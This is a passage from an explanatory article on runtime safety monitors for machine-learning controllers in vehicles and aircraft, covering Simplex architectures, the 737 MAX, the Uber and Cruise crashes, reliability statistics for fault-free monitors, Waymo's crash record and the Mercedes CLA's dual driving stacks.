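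However, the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps, which filter out noise, could in principle discard a real obstacle. The guarantee also depends on the lidar detecting its reflected beams. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. A range of 1 metre would leave no guarantee at any speed, because the method needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle, and the lowest beam reaches the road only at 3.9 metres. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection rule to air taxis, with similar conditions on range and obstacle size.

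The false alarms that Jha and colleagues predicted do occur. The monitor has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for an object beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. In simulator tests, the researchers replayed commands recorded on an empty road, as if the network had detected no obstacles, and ran each set-up ten times.

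| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Both wrappers prevented every collision, and lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. Ten runs are too few to give precise rates, but a difference this large is probably not due to chance.

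Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that it may use an output of the learned system if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor then still protects the car if only the obstacle detector fails. If the lane detection is wrong as well, the monitor may mistake an obstacle straight ahead for one in the neighbouring lane, and the car will only coast towards it. In the experiment, both outputs came from one network using the same cameras and lidar, so glare or dirt could corrupt both at once. The proof doesn't establish how often that would happen.

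Jha and colleagues prefer to keep learned perception and check it continuously. They want the model of the surroundings to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world. The model can therefore include cars that don't exist, as long as it doesn't miss any real ones. The software uses the model to predict each sensor's next reading. If the error is small, the software adjusts the model slightly. A large error counts as a surprise, and a slower layer of software works out whether the sensor, the model or the world caused it.

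Suppose a car is following a van with a picture of a bicycle on its back. As the car gets closer, the camera software begins to report a bicycle. The model predicted a van, so this surprise triggers the slower layer, which can reject the bicycle because the road is a motorway. The same layer can add possible vehicles to the model, such as one hidden behind a lorry, so that the car's plans allow for them. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) argues that ambiguous and unfamiliar images should trigger the slower layer even without a surprise.

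The method can miss faults in the perception software, as its inventors point out. If the software can't detect red cars, the model will contain no red cars, the software will predict none, and the sensors will confirm the prediction until the car hits one. Jha and colleagues suggest looking for such faults in a few million miles of simulated driving. That should reveal a failure to detect red cars, but not a failure to detect an object that nobody thought to put in the simulator. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often surprises would occur when they should.

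Aircraft engineers have tried monitored perception on a simpler task, steering along a runway by camera. Collins Aerospace and its partners put monitors around a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft, and simulated a defect in the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) reports that the aircraft stayed safe.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes two networks that estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line. In a flight simulator, one had a small bias on one side of the line, while the other was better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. A monitor switches to the second network if the first stops meeting its requirements, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is adequate. But the monitor never has the aircraft's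 true position, so it has to infer errors from other onboard signals, which can also be wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for the first premise because a protective function, MCAS, was the source of the danger. MCAS contained no machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

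The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document, explained that false data from a single sensor activated MCAS, which then moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The same faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. If the sensor had been right, the commands would have been reasonable, so a proof covering only the control rule would not have revealed the problem.

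The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. An alert was meant to tell pilots when the two disagreed, but according to *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing did not disclose this. The redesigned software compares both sensors before it activates MCAS.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. If the aircraft can do without the function that relies on them, the software can leave that function off. A car has no neutral option when one detector reports a child ahead and the other reports an empty road, because continuing to drive means acting on the second report. A third detector could resolve the disagreement by majority vote, as long as fog doesn't impair two of the three at once.

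FAA (2022) also lists the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Both matter for wrappers, because if a wrapper can overrule a controller without limit, a single false reading can do serious harm. Engineers may therefore want to restrict what a wrapper can do until a second source confirms the danger, though in an emergency brake, waiting for confirmation would delay the braking.

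### Ice, worn brakes and other limits

The second premise concerns the physical system being controlled. On ice, the simulated car from Perception Simplex might be able to brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 7.5. Its speed limit would then fall from 17.71 to about 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. If it drove onto the ice at 17.71 m/s, it would still hit a stationary car at about 16.5 m/s, even though the monitor would detect that car at 21 metres and brake at once. Worn brakes have the same effect on a smaller scale.

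Software can check such assumptions during operation. The model monitor from the highway study does this, though it was too sensitive for the simulator. He and Schumann's runway monitor also checks requirements on the environment and looks for known types of failure. Jha and colleagues recommend a separate, simple monitor with its own sensors to check that the machine is still in its operating domain, such as a motorway in daylight.

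Limits that a machine rarely reaches are harder to check. In ordinary traffic, a car may never brake harder than 2 m/s². Its stops then confirm that the brakes and the road can deliver 2 m/s², but not the 5 m/s² that the proof assumes. If the car relied only on what it had observed, it would have to keep about 184 metres from the car in front at 30 m/s, almost four times the usual gap. Engineers can justify a shorter gap with a hard test stop before the trip, or with road temperatures and wheel-slip measurements, but these are still indirect evidence about the next stretch of road.

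Nobody can test the brakes of the car in front. Suppose it brakes at 9 m/s² when the model allows for 8. It stops 6.25 metres shorter than the model allows for, and a follower at the minimum gap hits it at about 8 m/s. A monitor could detect the violation only after the emergency had begun, when the follower was about to brake fully anyway. Engineers could still use the measurement afterwards to raise the assumed braking limit for every other car in the fleet.

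Sometimes software enforces only part of the operating domain. When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, the system could start only on roads that Uber had mapped. Uber also ruled out heavy rain and snow, but relied on the person in the driver's seat to check the weather, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The design did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

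### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, at a point with no crosswalk. The sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternately as both, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path. Jha and colleagues use the crash as an argument for their method because the software let each new reading override what it had already established.

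The crash is also the clearest failure of the third premise, that the wrapper is on and acts in time. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator at the start of that second.

When it ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if braking at up to 7 m/s² could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

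Calculations from the recorded speeds show that the car could have slowed much more without the delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, immediate full braking would have stopped it in just under 21 metres, leaving almost no margin for the distance travelled while the brakes built up force. Even braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. One second later, only about 3.5 metres remained, and full braking would have reduced the speed to no less than about 36 mph.

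The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its switched-off system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors were ideal and that the woman walked steadily in a straight line. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. The figures are therefore a favourable estimate by the manufacturer. But Volvo's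 system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, while Uber's never braked hard.

Any operator will have Uber's reasons for the delay, so keeping a wrapper always on is not a simple solution. A safeguard that often brakes for nothing annoys passengers and may cause rear-end collisions, so people are tempted to delay, restrict or disconnect it. A wrapper's false alarms can therefore make the machine less safe, even if each unnecessary stop is harmless. A badly coordinated wrapper can also interfere with a good decision. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a separate lane-keeping function steers it back.

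Engineers can directly fix the problems behind the Tempe crash. A brake controller can follow the stronger of two commands, and a car can keep self-driving turned off unless its wrapper signals that it is working. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even if braking can only make a collision less severe.

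A wrapper can respond too late even when it is switched on. The speed limit of 17.71 m/s in Perception Simplex assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the slowest measured times of the monitor's two parts add up to 48 milliseconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s. Those times exclude the wait for the next lidar scan, which can lower the limit much more. In the main tests of Synergistic Simplex, the lidar delivered two scans per second, and a half-second wait would lower the limit for the simulated car in Perception Simplex to about 14 m/s.

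### When stopping is not safe

The fourth premise failed in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over out of traffic, as it was designed to do in that case. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

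Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, since a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the fallback depended on a correct account of the car's surroundings, and here that account was wrong. Cruise changed its software to keep the car stationary after certain collisions. Staying put would be wrong on a railway crossing, though, so even a better rule depends on what the sensors can detect after an impact.

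A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by entering a state that is harmless without further control, as when a factory robot arm locks its brakes. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, until it reaches such a state. A car travelling at 30 m/s that slows at a gentle 2 m/s² needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop on the hard shoulder. During that time, its steering, brakes and enough of its perception have to keep working, whatever has just failed.

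Perception Simplex can only brake. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the neural network misses the deer, the monitor brakes. Once the network detects it, the monitor stops intervening, even if the car will then hit the deer, because avoiding it may cause a worse collision with other vehicles. The monitor cannot judge which collision would be worse.

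The danger of being hit from behind is real, though hard to measure. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show how many of the test cars had braked unexpectedly.

The car has to stop less often if the monitor sends missed obstacles to the planner. In a separate simulation of *Synergistic Simplex* by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor sent the position of a missed obstacle to a planner that could take it into account. The car changed lanes in time and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. When the planner can't find a safe route, the car can still only brake.

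Even switching off a standing humanoid robot is dangerous, because it balances by constantly correcting its posture and falls without power. A rigid pole with its weight one metre above the ground, leaning by 3 degrees, reaches 45 degrees in just over a second. A robot of that height may weigh as much as a person, and it may fall on someone. Kneeling or sitting down is a safer fallback, but it requires working motors, battery and balancing software. An emergency stop that cuts the power, the standard safeguard for a robot arm bolted to the floor, would therefore prevent the robot from lowering itself safely.

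Some patients depend on a medical device to keep working. If a ventilator stops, a patient who can't breathe unaided may die within minutes. An insulin pump is less urgent, but neither stopping it nor leaving it running is safe indefinitely. A long interruption lets blood sugar rise dangerously, while too much insulin, which a faulty glucose sensor can cause the pump to deliver, can lower it dangerously within hours. A reasonable fallback is for the pump to return to a fixed dose that a doctor set beforehand and sound an alarm, which gives someone time to step in.

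When a human operator is part of the fallback, the safety argument must include an assumption about how people behave. In the Tempe crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings.

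The 737 MAX pilots were paying attention, but their task was harder than Boeing had assumed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and MCAS kept activating. According to the congressional findings, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. After the second crash, the NTSB criticised the FAA for allowing assumptions about pilots' reactions without clear guidance on what happens when several alarms go off at once. It called for better ways to validate such assumptions before an aircraft enters service.

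## From a proof to a failure rate

A proof shows that a machine is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often those assumptions will fail. People who decide whether a car or an aircraft may carry passengers usually want a failure rate. Testing can provide one only for fairly common failures. For rarer ones, engineers have to combine test results with their confidence in the proof.

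### Why the requirements are rates

The best-known requirement of this kind, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), limits catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows why the limit is so strict, using the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of failure. For the fleet to expect no more than one such failure in its lifetime, each kind may occur only about once in 10⁹ hours.

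For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's automatic shutdown, engineers instead state the requirement as a probability of failure on demand. This is the probability that the system fails when it has to act.

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and a given program either contains a fault or doesn't. As Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program receives inputs from its surroundings in an unpredictable order, so it reaches its faults at random times.

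### What testing can show

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For np = 3, this is about 5%. So if p were 3/n or more, a clean run of n miles would happen at most 5% of the time. After such a run, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

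*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that a self-driving car is no worse, its developers need about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

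The table gives the miles needed for three claims, each with 95% confidence. The column headings give the human rates per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a run without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
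| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For aircraft, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

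Developers also fix the faults they find, and one might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed faults. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough for that flight, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

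The tests must also resemble real use. The first highway network completed 1,000 runs in ordinary traffic without a crash, which by the rule of three supports a crash rate below 0.3% per run. That bound was valid only for ordinary traffic, and the same network crashed almost every time in the harder test with emergency stops.

### What prior confidence adds

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics lets them include what they already believe. Littlewood and Strigini first work out what happens without any such belief. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

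t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million more only if they believed nearly as much before the test. In the simplest version of the formula, the test raises the median time to failure from 999,000 hours to 1,000,000.

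A prior belief therefore needs good reasons, and a full description of one involves many choices that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few numbers and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults and makes no claim about how bad it is otherwise. After n demands without a failure, the probability of failure on the next demand is

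0.1 × p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

where p is the failure probability of the program if it is faulty. If p is large, testing would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if p is tiny, the fault hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, near p = 1/n, and gives about 0.039/n. After 30,000 clean demands, that is 1.3 in a million. An assessor who started out considering every failure probability equally likely would get 33 in a million from the same test.

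An assessor has to justify the 90% figure, which might be possible for a short program with a machine-checked proof but hardly for a neural network with millions of weights.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby showed how confidence in a simple component can support a claim about a system that also contains a complex one. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor by itself.

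The complex system is channel A, and the simple one is channel B. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA. Channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning it may have no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. The probability that it has such a fault is pB.

The theorem needs these conditions:

- Either channel alone can make the system safe.
- The demand comes at random from those the system meets in real use.
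- If B is perfect, it never fails on any demand.
- The two channels share as little equipment as possible, and the analysis treats failures of worn or broken hardware separately.

If A succeeds or B is perfect, the system is safe. It can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
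= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB
= pA × pB

The last step works because whether B's design contains a fault doesn't depend on the current demand. Once pA is known, learning that B has a fault gives no further information about whether A will fail on that demand.

With pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³, the system fails on at most one demand in ten million. By the rule of three, testing needs 30,000 failure-free demands to support the figure for A and 30 million to support the figure for the whole system.

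In a car, A is the learned controller and B is the monitor with its fallback. The controller runs continuously, not on demand, so Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with a rate. If the controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and pB is 10⁻³, a dangerous action gets past the monitor at most once in 10 million hours. This version covers only detecting danger, and the fallback still has to bring the car to safety.

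The result is an average over two possibilities. The monitor never misses anything with probability 0.999, and it might miss everything with probability 0.001. Putting the same monitor in a million cars doesn't spread this risk, because either all the cars have the fault or none do.

### Why perfection helps

Engineers often back up one fallible program with another. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, both fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent.

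Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each program fails on 10% of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if the programs fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

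Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't rule out such joint failures in very reliable programs. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure.

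Hard demands don't affect the theorem in this way. A channel without faults handles hard and easy demands equally well, and the bound already assumes that a channel with faults fails whenever A does. The programs in the example are affected because each one's success depends on how hard the demand is.

### Shared sensors and shared misunderstandings

The theorem treats pA and pB as known, but people have to estimate them, and the same mistake can spoil both estimates. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood what the system must do, in which case both channels are useless. Otherwise pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. Averaged over both cases, pA is about 0.0101 and pB about 0.0110, and their product is roughly 1 in 9,000. But the right answer is about 1 in 100, because the system is certain to fail in the 1% case.

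Littlewood and Rushby therefore take such shared causes out and add them separately:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

C is the probability of a problem that defeats both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause failures. With pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the product alone, and it would still be 10⁻⁵ if the monitor were flawless.

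Shared sensors belong in C. If a controller and its monitor use the same lidar, and fog blinds it in one dangerous situation in 100,000, no proof about the monitor's software will bring the failure probability below that. Nor could such a proof remove the risk from a single faulty sensor like the one behind the 737 MAX crashes. Giving the monitor its own sensors, which fail in different weather, may therefore improve safety more than a better proof would.

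Designers can also introduce a common cause of failure while trying to avoid false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken assumption about when a fuel computer counts as healthy.

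Assessors can avoid choosing a value for C. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* lets them multiply the bounds they claim and add their doubts about each. Someone who is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that their product is below 10⁻⁸. The system could be much worse in the remaining 15%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also allows for beliefs that depend on each other, and it relaxes perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

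### Estimating the chance of a fault

The weakest number in the calculation is pB, the probability that the design contains a fault, because no test measures it. Testing can support pA, since 30,000 realistic demands are feasible for many systems. The best evidence for pB is a simple design, a precise statement of what it must do, a machine-checked proof, and tests without failures. Any test failure disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel.

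They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for pB, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Their own example uses 10⁻² for pB, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻⁵ for C, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

A track record would help, but it would have to be long. If a method has produced n perfect designs in n attempts, and an assessor starts with no opinion about it, the chance that the next design is perfect is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. Ten successes leave a one-in-twelve chance of a fault. To reduce that chance to 10⁻³, the method needs 998 successes in a row.

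Proved monitors for learned controllers have no comparable record. In both the highway study and the off-road project, the proof was correct but its model didn't match the simulator or vehicle it was meant to describe. Two such cases among so few projects suggest that 10⁻³ is optimistic for a new machine, at least until engineers have compared the model with careful measurements.

pB doesn't cover some gaps between the model and the world. For example, a monitor may assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², which is true in all but a few emergencies. Because the accuracy of such an assumption varies between demands, Littlewood and Rushby argue for measuring it as a reliability rather than a probability of perfection. The learned controller is also likely to fail when the car in front has unusually good brakes, so failure of the assumption should be counted among the common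 causes.

### False activations

A monitor can also act when it shouldn't, and the other channel gives no protection against that error. If the monitor brakes for a shadow, the car brakes even if the learned controller is driving perfectly.

Suppose the learned controller would cause a crash once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such case in 1,000. That leaves one crash in 10 million hours. Suppose the monitor also brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end crash. That adds one crash per million hours, ten times as many as the missed cases cause. The car is still about 90 times safer than without the monitor, but engineers would gain far more from reducing false alarms than from improving detection.

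The harm from a false activation depends on what the monitor does. In the A340, the right response would have been to warn the pilots, who could have checked the fuel themselves. A false activation did more harm in 1997 on American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while as they struggled to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that its software met the specification would have succeeded.

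Littlewood and Rushby estimate that if false activations are dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause them may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely activate by mistake, a probability of around 10⁻³ may be low enough.

### What Waymo's record supports

Counting accidents in service avoids most of these estimates. A fleet's record includes sensor faults, wrong models, failed fallbacks and needless braking, whether or not anyone anticipated them. The largest such record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

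| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury claim is strong because Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to be chance. The human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered an earlier period and counted crashes serious enough for a police report. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for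 human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026).

The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Needless braking would cause more rear-end crashes, but any false activations haven't cancelled out the benefit.

The claim about serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had an estimated 58. Even so, if that estimate is right, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true rate is less than 14% of the human rate.

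Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance. Even if no one had died, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where these cars did little or no driving. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. Waymo might reach that distance within a few years.

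All these figures apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing, so these events would not change its injury statistics. The regulator still had good reason to act, because a car that drives into a closed work zone at freeway speed may kill someone the next time. By the end of the month,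 Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### After a software update

The rule of three assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's cars have changed, but the company pools the miles from many software versions because splitting them up would leave too few for each. The pooled figure describes the service's record so far well, but it is weaker evidence about the version a passenger rides in today.

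In principle, a single bad update could make a car arbitrarily dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about repairs to safety-critical software. In their view, the only way to be sure that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time again. Most updates are probably harmless, and a long series of good ones is some evidence about the next. But that evidence is about the company's methods, and it grows with the number of updates, not miles driven.

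How fast a fleet can replace the lost evidence depends on the claim. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the fleet would have about 13 crashes in two weeks instead of 7. That increase is suspicious but could still be chance, and a few more weeks of driving would settle whether it was. The 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths would take more than a year, and the company would probably update the software again before then.

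A proved monitor preserves more of the evidence when engineers retrain the controller. If they leave the monitor and its sensors unchanged, their estimate of pB remains valid. The new controller may fail in different situations from the old one, but the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does. The engineers need new evidence only for pA, and another 30,000 demands without a failure would again support a value of 10⁻⁴.

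## Use in cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices

Most of the wrappers described so far have run only in simulators, laboratories and test vehicles. Fighter jets, factory robots and insulin pumps have used simpler ones for years, usually to guard against errors by a human pilot or conventional software. Carmakers are now putting wrappers around neural networks too, but they publish far less about these wrappers than researchers do.

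### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a compact saloon, offers a driver-assistance system called MB.Drive Assist Pro. It steers, brakes and changes lanes along a whole route while the driver supervises. Mercedes-Benz developed it with the chip company NVIDIA for Western markets and relies on Momenta in China.

NVIDIA's software runs two complete driving programs, or "stacks", in parallel. One is an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory (the path the car should follow next). The other is a classical stack with separate components for perception, prediction and planning, which engineers can test one by one.

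In the interview *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute*, Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, gives the fullest public account of how the two interact. He explains that the classical stack checks every trajectory from the network, at every frame, inside the car. Ksenia Se, who rode in a CLA for the newsletter Turing Post, gives the example of a junction with a "no right on red" sign, where the network may detect a gap and propose a turn, and the classical stack blocks it.

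In a diagram published by NVIDIA (2025), the network's plan either passes and goes to the controls or is replaced by a fallback plan. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a different trigger in a speech reported by TechInformed (2026), saying that the car goes back to the simpler stack when its confidence about a situation is low. The diagram includes both safety guardrails and uncertainty signals, so the car may use both tests.

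This is a Simplex architecture in outline, but none of these accounts gives the switching rule. They omit how much room a trajectory must leave around other road users, how uncertain the network's output must be before the fallback takes over, and how often the classical stack intervenes. Without the rule, nobody outside the companies can work out what the wrapper guarantees.

The delay matters too. Wu said that a classical stack usually needs several hundred milliseconds, whereas the network responds within 100 milliseconds. If the check in the CLA took 300 milliseconds, a car at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 metres before the check detected a pedestrian the network had missed. Wu did not say how long the check takes.

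The two stacks may also fail together. *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, from heise online, describes a test car with about ten cameras but no lidar, so both stacks presumably depend on much the same sensors.

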